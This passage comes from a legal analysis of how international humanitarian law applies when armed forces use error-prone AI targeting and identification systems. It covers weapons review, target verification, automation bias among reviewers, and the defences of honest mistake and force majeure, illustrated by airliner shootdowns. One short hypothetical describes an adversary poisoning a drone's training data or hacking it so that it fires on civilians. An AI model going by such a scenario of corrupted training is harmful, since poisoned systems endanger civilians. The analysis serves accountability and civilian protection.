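Under an abundance of caution, the force would also stop searching for this group until it had tested the software on stills from its own cameras. Once searches resumed, a trained examiner would compare the two faces without seeing the software's confidence score or the detective's opinion, and a senior officer would have to approve each arrest. If these checks caught four of the remaining six mistakes but delayed action on the 140 correct matches by two weeks, the delay would seem acceptable for shoplifting. The choice is much harder when the woman in the still has stabbed two people and may do it again.

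No international court seems to have adopted an abundance of caution as a separate standard. The existing cases fit better with a duty of reasonable care that becomes more demanding as the danger grows, the approach the arbitrators took in 1872. When the danger is great, the two standards may require nearly the same checks, because a reasonable army would want independent confirmation before bombing a house.

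Waiting can be dangerous too. If the police are using the face search to find a kidnapped child, the child could die during a two-week pause for a local test, so it isn't obvious which course is the cautious one. It makes sense to apply extra caution at the step that does the harm. The police can follow up a doubtful match quickly by knocking on a door, provided they don't lock anyone up on the strength of that match.

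Speed creates a similar problem in air defense. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which was not enough time for a second reviewer or a new test. Almost any additional check would have had to happen before the army deployed the battery.

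## What must armed forces do before acting on a system known to err?

The law of armed conflict imposes duties when a state chooses a system and when its officers decide to attack. Most of these duties are set out in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, though the United States and Israel have not joined it. The treaty's rules on attacks apply mainly to wars between states. The invented army is fighting insurgents, so most of its duties come from customary international law.

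| Duty | Article | Does custom impose it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Review new weapons | 36 | Disputed |
| Avoid weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective | 51(4) | Yes |
| Take constant care and verify targets | 57 | Very probably |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | 50 and 52 | Probably, but states disagree about how much doubt it takes |

### Reviewing the software before using it

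Article 36 applies while a state is still studying, developing or buying a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

Non-parties probably do not have the same duty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, which suggests that many parties ignore Article 36. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that the article reflects customary international law. Israel praises legal reviews without calling them a customary duty. Buchan derives a narrower duty from every state's obligation to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. On this view, a state must at least check a new weapon against that law before fielding it.

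Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software depends on what counts as a "means" of warfare. A weapon does the harm itself, but a means of warfare can be any equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that software like Lavender is a means of warfare because it helps people find targets, even if they make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain does not qualify. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review software that recommends targets unless it was an integral part of a weapon.

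In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja warn against settling this by definition and favor asking what the software does and whether international law regulates that function. This approach seems better because a list of names can determine who dies as much as the choice of missile does.

A known tendency to err limits what the reviewers can approve. If they have read that one in ten of the people the target recommender marks are civilians, they cannot honestly assume that it will mark only fighters in normal use. They can still approve it with conditions, and an obvious one is a workplace check for taxi drivers. Buchan suggests limiting a doubtful system to defensive purposes, to stable and predictable environments, or to use under direct human control. If no such limit is possible or adequate, the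 reviewers may have to reject the system.

A flaw discovered after approval is harder to deal with. Buchan would require a new review if the system changes materially, but not continuous reviews throughout its life. A software update that alters whom the system marks would presumably count as a material change. But if the army learns that the existing software confuses midwives with couriers, the weapon itself has not changed. The army should probably reopen the review anyway, because the reviewers misunderstood what the software does. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, and Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, argues that machine learning systems need repeated reviews.

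Reviewers also depend on others for their facts. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the manufacturer may hold most of the performance data, and that contracts and trade secrets can keep it from the state. States usually keep the reviews secret too. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose that US legislators ask defense officials directly how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians from it.

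### When is the system itself unlawful?

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice treated the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets as a basic rule of customary international law.

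A target recommender only suggests targets, so the legal test has to cover both the software and the people who check its output. Wolf argues that if an extremely high share of the software's flags are wrong and the operators do not correct them, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. Suppose that 2 percent of the adults in a district are fighters, and that 2 percent of the adults the software flags there are fighters. The list is then no better than a random selection of adults, and an army could not lawfully attack people because they were on it.

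Few systems that pass any serious trial will be that bad. A list that is 90 percent right contains a lot of information about who is a fighter, so the ban on indiscriminate weapons probably does not prohibit every use of the software. An army could lawfully use even a poor list to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone, if it gathered proper evidence before attacking anyone.

More often, a flaw makes a system unlawful only in some places or against some people. Wolf describes software trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, so it may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. In a region where civilians belong to the same group as the fighters, it could wrongly identify many civilians as fighters. The remedy is to keep the software out of that region, or to retrain it and test it there before anyone relies on it.

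Extra checks can remedy other flaws, but only if they catch the errors. If the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them civilians, and officers review every name, the review protects those civilians only if the officers recognise them and take them off the list.

| | Careful review | Weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians the officers reject | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Fighters they wrongly reject | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
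| Names they approve | 875 | 945 |
| Civilians among the approved names | 20 (2.3 percent) | 90 (9.5 percent) |

Two armies could both truthfully say that a person checked every target, even if one army's review was so weak that it barely changed the error rate. A state that relies on human review to make a flawed system lawful therefore needs to know how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

### Verifying targets, stage by stage

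Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. Wolf divides this task into three stages, because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian.

| Stage | Example of a mistake | Precautions Wolf discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: deciding which groups are lawful targets | The army treats everyone who sells food to the insurgents as a fighter | The same care as in an attack without AI, since states do not seem to use AI for this decision |
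| Classification: deciding who belongs to such a group | The software marks a taxi driver as a courier | Choosing a better method; measuring and improving the features it uses; raising the cutoff; adding human checks |
| Identification or location: finding that person | A drone follows a fighter's cousin, who now has his phone | Measuring these errors separately; requiring a closer match; adding human checks |

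Lawyers have sometimes treated verification as if it concerned only the first stage. Wolf argues convincingly that it should cover the later stages too. Carefully studying a factory and correctly concluding that it is a military target does not protect civilians if pilots then bomb from so high up that they hit a similar civilian factory nearby. During the Kosovo war, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building.

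The software's tendency to err matters most in classification. Software can sometimes detect what makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, which only tend to go with being a fighter. A uniform is usually a good proxy, but changing phones every few months is a weak one, so the software combines it with many others. If the data contain nothing that distinguishes taxi drivers from couriers, the software can't tell them apart, however much computing power it has.

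Wolf's first precaution is to measure what share of the people flagged by a set of features are not real targets. The army can then look for better features or raise the cutoff, though a strict cutoff can miss many real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 percent of the people who show every feature on the list are real targets, but half of all real targets don't show every feature and so are missed.

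The officers who review the list can catch mistakes in two ways. They can look at the data the software used and ask whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test, or they can check a feature the software did not use. The second method is likely to be more reliable for a known flaw. An officer who looks at the taxi driver's calls and journeys sees the same suspicious pattern that misled the software, but finding his taxi license gives the officer information the software did not have.

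### How much checking is feasible?

States may consider military as well as humanitarian factors when they decide which precautions are feasible. Wolf takes this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which can include delay, extra staff, danger to soldiers and missed targets. He adds that an army cannot use these disadvantages to justify an attack that fails the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality.

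A system's known error rate affects how much an extra check would help. Suppose a new check would halve the share of wrong flags. On a list of 1,000 flagged names, it would remove 100 mistakes if 20 percent of the flags are wrong, but only five if 1 percent are wrong. The army may be able to justify skipping the check when the error rate is 1 percent, but it would need a much better reason at 20 percent.

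Knowing the pattern of the errors also reduces the time needed to prevent them. If finding out where someone works takes two hours, checking 2,000 names takes 4,000 hours. A commander might reasonably call that impractical in the middle of an offensive. If the army knows that most of the mistakes concern the 200 taxi drivers on the list, it can check those drivers in 400 hours. Trial results that show such a pattern therefore make it harder to argue that verification was not feasible.

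Wolf's comparison leaves commanders a lot of discretion, since nobody can convert an hour's delay into a number of lives. A commander who wants to skip a check can exaggerate the harm of waiting. A court could at least ask how much harm the delay would have caused in that attack. A two-hour delay matters if the target is a rocket crew about to fire, but much less if the target is a low-ranking fighter who sleeps in the same house every night.

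Article 57 also requires armed forces to call off attacks on mistaken targets. A commander who learns that the software has been using an old list of phone owners cannot go ahead with planned strikes merely because someone had already approved them.

### Why a confidence score is not the law's "doubt"

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article sets a threshold for doubt. Read literally, the rule would cover even the slightest uncertainty, and armies could hardly ever attack fighters who don't wear uniforms. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information.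 The United States long denied that customary international law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it revised its military manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

For several reasons, if the software gives a man a score of 90 out of 100, the remaining 10 points do not measure the doubt about him.

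A score is not necessarily a probability, and even a probability that is accurate in one place can be wrong in another. Suppose that one adult in ten in a district is a fighter, and that 90 percent of the people there with a certain score are fighters. The behavior that produced the score has raised the odds that a person is a fighter from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. In a quieter district where only one adult in a hundred is a fighter, the odds start at 1:99. If the behavior is equally good evidence there, the same factor raises them to 81:99, or a probability of about 45 percent. A person with that score is then more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, although the system still displays 90.

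The software may also measure something other than the legal criterion. A high score for belonging to an organization does not show whether a man fights for it or works in its civilian administration.

Finally, whether there is doubt in the legal sense depends on everything the decision-maker knows or should have found out, including about the software. An officer who has read that the system confuses taxi drivers with couriers has a reason to doubt a taxi driver's score even if it is 99. Conversely, if the software gives a man a score of 30 but a patrol watches him firing a mortar, the low score is no reason to treat him as a protected civilian.

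Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may decline if states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment. The danger is greatest when an army turns a score into a rule, such as automatic approval above 80, because officers then have no opportunity to consider doubts the score does not reflect.

### Why there is no agreed accuracy threshold

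No treaty requires a targeting system to be right 95 or 99 percent of the time, and Wolf does not propose a figure. Vestner (2024) explains in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that setting one is difficult partly because the law of targeting relies on broad standards, such as the judgment of a reasonable commander, whereas software needs precise parameters. Vestner expects the use of AI to make the law more precise over time.

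A single limit on error would be hard to set. States would first have to agree on which error rate to limit, since a system can correctly clear 99.8 percent of civilians while one in ten of its flags is wrong. An average could also hide a much higher error rate for some groups, such as taxi drivers. The acceptable risk depends on the circumstances. Soldiers under fire from a building have to accept uncertainty that would be indefensible in a strike planned over three weeks. A fixed limit of 5 percent might encourage armies to treat killing up to five civilians in every hundred targets as permitted, even when a phone call would have saved them.

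The law sets no threshold, but armies still have to choose one when they set the software's cutoff. The state should record who chose it, what error rate they expected and why they rejected a stricter cutoff. This record would not prove that the choice was lawful, but without it the state would find it difficult to show that anyone weighed the risk to civilians.

### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

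The legal case for using flawed software depends largely on the officer who reviews its output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

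People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. This rose to 25 percent among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. The pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it too much. But the figures include people who switched because the advice was right, so they don't show how often people accepted the AI's errors.

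In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

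| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| The same, counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |

The second row, which is more useful for judging human review, suggests that wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about one time in twelve. The cadets followed advice more often when they had heard that its source was well tested, while the comparison group made almost no distinction. This is encouraging because it suggests that an army can make its reviewers more careful by telling them about a system's weaknesses. However, the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds and took the survey three years after the public did.

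Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is hard to take at face value because only about half of the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. It seems to count people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. But people can reject correct output from a machine. According to the same paper, the crew of the USS Vincennes did so in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that their ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

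The experiment probably overstates how well human review would work with a target recommender. The cadets looked at the aircraft and answered before they saw the advice, whereas the invented army's officers see the software's recommendation first. The cadets also had a picture that contained the answer, but an officer may have only the phone records that led to the software's error.

However, real officers have more reason to be careful than students playing a game. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of that kind did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. An officer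 who has 200 names to approve by evening may be an expert but still have the same incentive to rush as those workers.

Improving the software may not help reviewers catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 300 correct names in a row will find it hard to look closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so an army cannot yet rely on published research to show that its reviewers are good enough.

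### The military case for speed

Armies want this software mainly because it is fast. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

Speed can save lives, including those of civilians. A mobile rocket launcher may fire on a town and disappear within ten minutes. An army that spends an hour verifying the target will be too late to protect anyone, and soldiers may die because their opponents decided faster. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters also argue that AI makes operations more accurate and improves compliance with the law. Article 57 leaves room for these arguments because it requires only feasible precautions.

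Speed is a reason to skip a check only if the army would lose something by waiting. A bridge, for example, will still be there tomorrow. The software also saves time that the army can spend on verification. If it cuts the work on a target from ten hours to ten minutes, an extra hour of checking still leaves the army more than eight hours ahead. Likewise, a corps that replaced 2,000 people with 20 could add 100 reviewers and still need only 6 percent of the original staff.

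Fast attacks also give an army less time to discover its mistakes. If it strikes 100 targets a day and takes a week to find out who was killed, it will have carried out about 700 strikes before the first results arrive. An error that affects every taxi driver could recur throughout that week, even if an officer approved each name. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. An army that knows its system errs could limit the damage by starting with a few strikes and waiting for the results before speeding up.

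## Does an honest mistake or a malfunction excuse the state?

An army can review its software, verify its targets and still kill the wrong person. The state then has two possible defenses. One is mistake of fact, meaning that the state acted on a false belief that would have made the act lawful if true, such as the belief that a taxi driver was an insurgent courier. The other is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation.

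The International Law Commission's 2001 articles list six circumstances that excuse a state, including force majeure but not mistake. A state that pleads mistake must therefore show that the primary rule allows for mistakes, so the same honest error may be lawful under one rule and a breach of another. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) describes the treatment of such mistakes as fragmented across four branches of international law.

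### Does a reasonable mistake break the rule?

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that the law of armed conflict leaves room for some honest mistakes. As Hathaway and Khan recount, he divides them into reasonable and unreasonable ones. An unreasonable mistake always breaks the law because the attacker has neglected some duty, usually the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Milanovic puts NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in this category. The crew sincerely thought the building was a Yugoslav military supply office, but they were relying on an outdated map, and the error could have been caught in many ways. If an army follows every rule on precautions and still kills a civilian by mistake, Milanovic finds no rule that it has broken. This isn't explicit in any treaty, so he infers it from how the rules fit together.

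The opposing view is that the state is responsible for the result. The treaties' ban on making civilians the object of attack does not mention what the attacker believed. This omission looks deliberate, because the treaties do mention a state of mind when they list the gravest breaches. Holding the state responsible is also arguably fairer, since the state chose to fire the missile and the dead man's family did nothing to create the danger.

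Pacholska sets out both readings and finds more support for the first, which requires intent, because directing an attack at civilians seems to imply some intent. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission declined to hold Eritrea responsible for shelling that had destroyed civilian property, because the evidence did not show that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. England's High Court described the rule in 2017 as a ban on intentional attacks. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret it as requiring intent.

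This support is fairly thin. The High Court case concerned arms exports to Saudi Arabia, so the remark was arguably unnecessary to the decision. Some scholars add that states often pay victims' families without admitting liability, as if the law had permitted the attack. Pacholska rejects that argument because states also make such payments for obvious violations.

The two readings often lead to the same answer when software has a known flaw. If the taxi driver dies because nobody looked up his license, the army failed to take a feasible precaution and is in breach under both readings. The answers differ only if the officers checked everything they could and the driver still looked like a courier because a passenger had left a military radio on the back seat.

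Mistakes about whether to use force against another state are harder to excuse. The UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", which can be read to require an actual attack. Milanovic tentatively accepts an honest and reasonable mistake here, but only in response to a threat that leaves no time for deliberation. This limit makes sense, since otherwise a government could spend a month planning a war based on a false intelligence report and then call it self-defense. The limit would also exclude most uses of a target recommender, though not an air defense system that gives its crew a minute to decide.

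### Three airliners shot down in error

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had believed they were defending the ship from an attacking aircraft. It suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other countries seemed to agree. Their reaction is some of the best evidence that states accept honest mistake as a defense, although most of those governments were American allies.

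It is harder to say that the crew's mistake was reasonable. The US investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. No court ruled on the question, because Iran and the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Papp (2016) noted that the Court had never decided the merits of any case about an attack on an aircraft.

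Iran made a similar mistake on January 8, 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq earlier that day and was expecting retaliation. It first blamed mechanical trouble for the crash, then admitted to what it called human error. Iran's aviation authority later said that the missile crew had not realigned its radar after moving the launcher, so the radar showed the plane coming from the wrong direction.

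Milanovic concluded that this mistake, even if honest, was unreasonable, and that Iran had violated the victims' human rights. The law of armed conflict did not apply because Iran was not at war with any of the countries involved. The law review post *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) goes further and argues that an airliner's mere presence can never justify destroying it in self-defense, whatever the mistake. That principle alone does not settle the matter, because the crew did not think they were firing at an airliner. A stronger argument against Iran is that it kept its airspace open to airliners on a night when its missile crews expected an attack.

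Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran in the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under a 1971 treaty that requires states to prevent and punish the sabotage of civil aircraft. The Court has not decided the merits, and because the case rests on that treaty, its judgment may not settle the dispute about mistakes.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to an answer in July 2025, when it ruled on the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. A Russian-supplied Buk missile destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing 298 people. The court found that the missile was fired intentionally, but "most likely in the mistaken belief" that the plane was a military aircraft, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. It still held Russia responsible for violating the right to life.

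According to a summary by ULAG, a Ukrainian legal organization, the judges stressed in paragraph 455 that the missile's exceptionally destructive power left the people on board no chance of survival. In paragraph 459, they found that those responsible had not met the duty to identify the target and verify that it was military. The European Court of Human Rights itself said that nobody had taken any measures to verify the target, and that this showed a "cavalier attitude" to civilians.

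So an honest belief was not enough. Because this crew had checked nothing, the judgment does not show how the court would have treated a careful crew that made the same mistake. Milanovic and Shah had discussed the treatment of mistakes at length in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief*, but even Milanovic's test gives Russia no defense on these facts.

The judges also found, in paragraph 465, that Russia had taken no measures before the launch to reduce the danger that the Buk posed to civilian flights, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026) recounts. The danger was easy to see, because MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet on an agreed route and a Buk can hit targets at about 80,000 feet.

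The Council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reached a similar result in June 2025 under a rule that does not mention intention or belief. It decided that Russia had breached its duty to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

### When no single person made the mistake

A plea of mistake usually concerns what one person believed at one moment. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that this poorly describes errors made with military AI. Bo is replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who expects autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers and sees their malfunctions as no worse for accountability than soldiers' accidents.

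Bo answers that human and machine errors are often impossible to separate. Programmers choose which features the software looks for, other workers label the data, and the software's output then influences officers' decisions. Bo uses the lawyer Jonathan Kwik's term "forced errors" for some mistakes that a person finally makes but that earlier choices in the system had made inevitable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came close to a forced error, because they decided to fire but other people had written the missile criteria and trained them to trust the computer. Iran's misaligned radar would also be hard to classify as a purely human or purely mechanical error.

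Bo's main concern is war crimes, where a prosecutor has to find a guilty individual. Studies of aviation accidents suggest that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, even when automated systems had much of the control. State responsibility avoids some of this difficulty, because a court can examine what the military programmer, the procurement official and the officer at the screen each contributed to the error.

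Hathaway and Khan make a related argument about recurring mistakes. In the more than 1,300 US military assessments they studied, investigators treated each strike as a separate event, so that, they complain, "the slate is wiped clean after every strike." In one case, an attack on two snipers in the Iraqi neighborhood of al-Jadida killed 101 civilians. The military still considered the strike proportionate because those who approved it did not know that civilians, or a weapons cache, were there.

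They suggest that a state's duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions includes identifying repeated errors and correcting the systems that cause them. They also propose adjusting a military's predictions of civilian harm based on how accurate its past predictions were. In a simple version, an army that had predicted 20 civilian deaths over a year but caused 60 would triple its future estimates. It would then have to justify a strike expected to kill two civilians as if it would kill six.

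The proposed adjustment goes well beyond present law, which assesses proportionality one strike at a time. The duty to correct repeated errors has a better basis, but Hathaway and Khan acknowledge that the law as traditionally understood does not require states to actively learn from their mistakes. They discuss AI only in a footnote, where they ask whether people who set up such systems must detect and fix errors. Their argument still applies naturally to software. If an army keeps running a model that confuses taxi drivers with couriers, it becomes less and less plausible to describe each death as an isolated accident.

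### Was it reasonable to deploy the system?

If a state knew about a flaw before the accident, a court should ask whether it was reasonable to deploy the system, as well as whether it was reasonable to fire. The Patriot crew's decision to fire might pass as reasonable, since they had about a minute and the screen showed an incoming missile. But the people who chose the criteria for identifying missiles and the crew's training had months to decide, and they worked for the same state.

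This approach has some support in existing law. The duty to verify targets applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. In the MH17 case, the European Court of Human Rights considered the danger of the Buk's presence separately from the failure to identify the plane.

The approach also follows from what makes a belief reasonable. A driver who knows his speedometer reads too low cannot claim he reasonably believed he was within the speed limit. If the garage knew about the fault and never told him, his belief may be reasonable, but the garage bears some responsibility. In an army, the driver and the garage belong to the same state, so the state would still bear that responsibility.

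Critics can object that this turns every error into negligence by hindsight. A thorough test report on a complex system might list 200 weaknesses. Almost any later accident will resemble one of them, so a lawyer can claim that the state knew about the problem. Officials might respond by testing less or writing less down, which would make civilians less safe.

This objection is serious, but it applies mostly to the use of later information. Reasonableness depends on what officials knew, or should have found out, when they made the decision, whether that was two years or two seconds before the strike. A court would need to ask how common and how serious the error looked at the time, what preventing it would have required, and whether that precaution would have prevented this particular death.

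These questions exclude many claims based on hindsight. An army acted unreasonably by any of these measures if it had learned that a tenth of the people its software marked were civilians, many of them taxi drivers, and then killed a taxi driver without doing a two-hour workplace check. But if the army also knew that the software had mistaken a beekeeper's smoker for a weapon once in 50,000 trials, the later death of a beekeeper would not make the deployment unreasonable. The army's knowledge about taxi drivers would also be irrelevant if an officer killed a schoolteacher because he had mistyped an address.

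The burden of proof may decide some of the difficult cases between these. Ashley Deeks would require the state to show that its error was reasonable. That seems fair, because the state holds the test results and can keep a record of why it accepted the risk. A record written before the accident is also the state's best protection against being judged in hindsight.

### Can a malfunction be force majeure?

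Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's text, a state that pleads force majeure must show three things:

- an irresistible force or an unforeseen event occurred
- it was beyond the state's control
- it made compliance materially impossible, and not just more difficult

A plea of force majeure fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk of it. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) suggests that a state might be excused if an aircraft in distress accidentally released its bombs and the state could not have avoided the distress. The paper also describes a 1906 case in which gunners practicing on a French warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship. France was not excused because the gunners had been careless.

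Albader argues that force majeure can never excuse violations caused by fully autonomous weapons. Malfunctions are foreseeable, since a semi-autonomous weapon killed several South African soldiers in 2007, and they are within the state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon. Hacking is also a well-known danger. Albader accepts that a state might show that it could not regain control of a hijacked weapon, but argues that it assumed this risk by deploying the weapon. Otherwise, states could escape responsibility by calling every failure unforeseen.

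The conclusion is attractive, but parts of the argument are too broad. If choosing to deploy a weapon ruled out force majeure, choosing to fly an aircraft would too, yet Albader accepts that force majeure might apply when an aircraft gets into distress. The argument about assumed risk is also doubtful. Albader compares autonomous weapons with space objects, for which a launching state is absolutely liable if they cause damage on the ground, but states expressly accepted that liability in a treaty. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state must assume a risk unequivocally, and towards those to whom it owes the obligation, so switching on a weapon that might fail is not enough.

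Albader finally argues that nothing can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not set it aside. If the ban on attacking civilians is such a norm, force majeure cannot excuse a breach of it, whatever the cause. The International Court of Justice called the basic rules of armed conflict "intransgressible" in 1996 but did not decide whether they were peremptory. Even if they are, a complainant must first prove a breach, and on Milanovic's reading a state may not have breached the ban if its weapon strayed despite every precaution.

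Pacholska's distinction between mechanical malfunctions and design failures is more useful than a complete ban on pleading force majeure. Lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but a design failure may mean that the state did not review the weapon properly. A known tendency to err belongs with design failures. When the target recommender marks a taxi driver as a courier, the software is working as it did in the trials, so the event is not unforeseen, and the army can still comply with the law by not attacking him.

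### Flawed, poisoned and interacting systems

Deeks applies these defenses to three hypothetical accidents involving armed underwater drones that can fire without human approval. She assumes states must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, but stresses that there is little state practice to rely on.

In the first accident, the drones are flawed, although State A has put them through its standard tests, including tests in realistic conditions. They mistake two of State B's warships, passing peacefully through A's waters, for an imminent attack and sink them. If only the result mattered, A would clearly have committed a wrong. Under Deeks's standard, it may not have, provided it can prove that it took reasonable precautions and that the error amounted to an honest and reasonable mistake. If the law required additional checks, such as tests against an adversarial system, she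 thinks A would probably fail the standard, because those checks should have revealed the problem. A reasonable state would also deactivate the drones and retest them. The law of armed conflict adds little here beyond a question about A's weapons review, since warships are lawful targets in wartime.

In the second scenario, State B secretly corrupts the training data for State A's drones or hacks the finished system. The drones then fire on State C's naval operations center and on a State C cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers. If B corrupted the data before A's tests, Deeks thinks A is probably responsible, assuming that a reasonable state would have secured the data and noticed the damage in testing. If B struck after the tests and A had reasonable security, A could argue that it had met the standard or that the attack was force majeure. Deeks leaves this open, because others would reply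 that A should have foreseen such interference.

Deeks's answer is more convincing than Albader's blanket rule because it gives A a legal reason to invest in security. She also considers whether A could say that B had coerced it, but B hijacked the drones, which is not quite coercion. If B could foresee that its interference would make the drones launch missiles, there is a stronger case that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. It also arguably violated the law of armed conflict by enabling an indiscriminate attack. If B could not foresee the launch, it still seems at least to have unlawfully intervened in A's affairs.

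C may retaliate against A before anyone knows what happened. Deeks says A would need to contact C immediately and perhaps share forensic evidence about the drones. That evidence could prevent a war as well as support a legal defense.

The third accident involves two systems that each work as designed. A's drones approach B's drones just outside A's territorial sea and probe them with sonar. B's drones jam the sonar, A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones sink A's with missiles. Each state had tested its own system, but neither had expected it to meet another unmanned system. Deeks considers whether both states could plead force majeure and concludes that the better view is that both acted unreasonably. She says such an encounter might have been unforeseeable in 2015, but many states now use these drones and should expect it. She finds no violation of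 the law of armed conflict, because the warning shots hit nothing and the missiles hit military equipment.

This last result shows that the first state to suffer a new kind of failure may have a good excuse, but that the same excuse is much weaker for other states once the failure is widely known.

### Can a state owe compensation without having committed a wrong?

A state may owe compensation even if its defense succeeds. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's text leaves open whether a state that relies on an excuse such as force majeure must compensate for material loss. The article does not itself create a duty to pay, so a claimant would need another basis, such as a treaty or an agreement between the states.

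In the first drone accident, Deeks thinks State A might have to pay for B's warships even if its error was reasonable, though she notes that this is debatable. But Article 27 covers excuses for conduct that would otherwise be wrongful. It does not clearly apply if, as Milanovic argues for the law of armed conflict, a reasonable mistake means that the state never breached the rule. A victim's family could then have a better chance of compensation when a missile's guidance system fails in an unforeseen way than when an officer identifies the wrong man despite taking care. It is hard to see why the family should bear the loss only in the second case.

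States can avoid the problem by paying voluntarily, as the United States did after Iran Air 655. But a state may choose not to pay, and paying does not oblige it to fix the system. Article 27 is stricter once an excuse ends, because the state must then comply with its obligation again. If hackers take over a state's drones and its engineers regain control in the morning, force majeure cannot excuse an attack that the state lets the drones carry out that afternoon.

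## What does the strike on the Minab school show?

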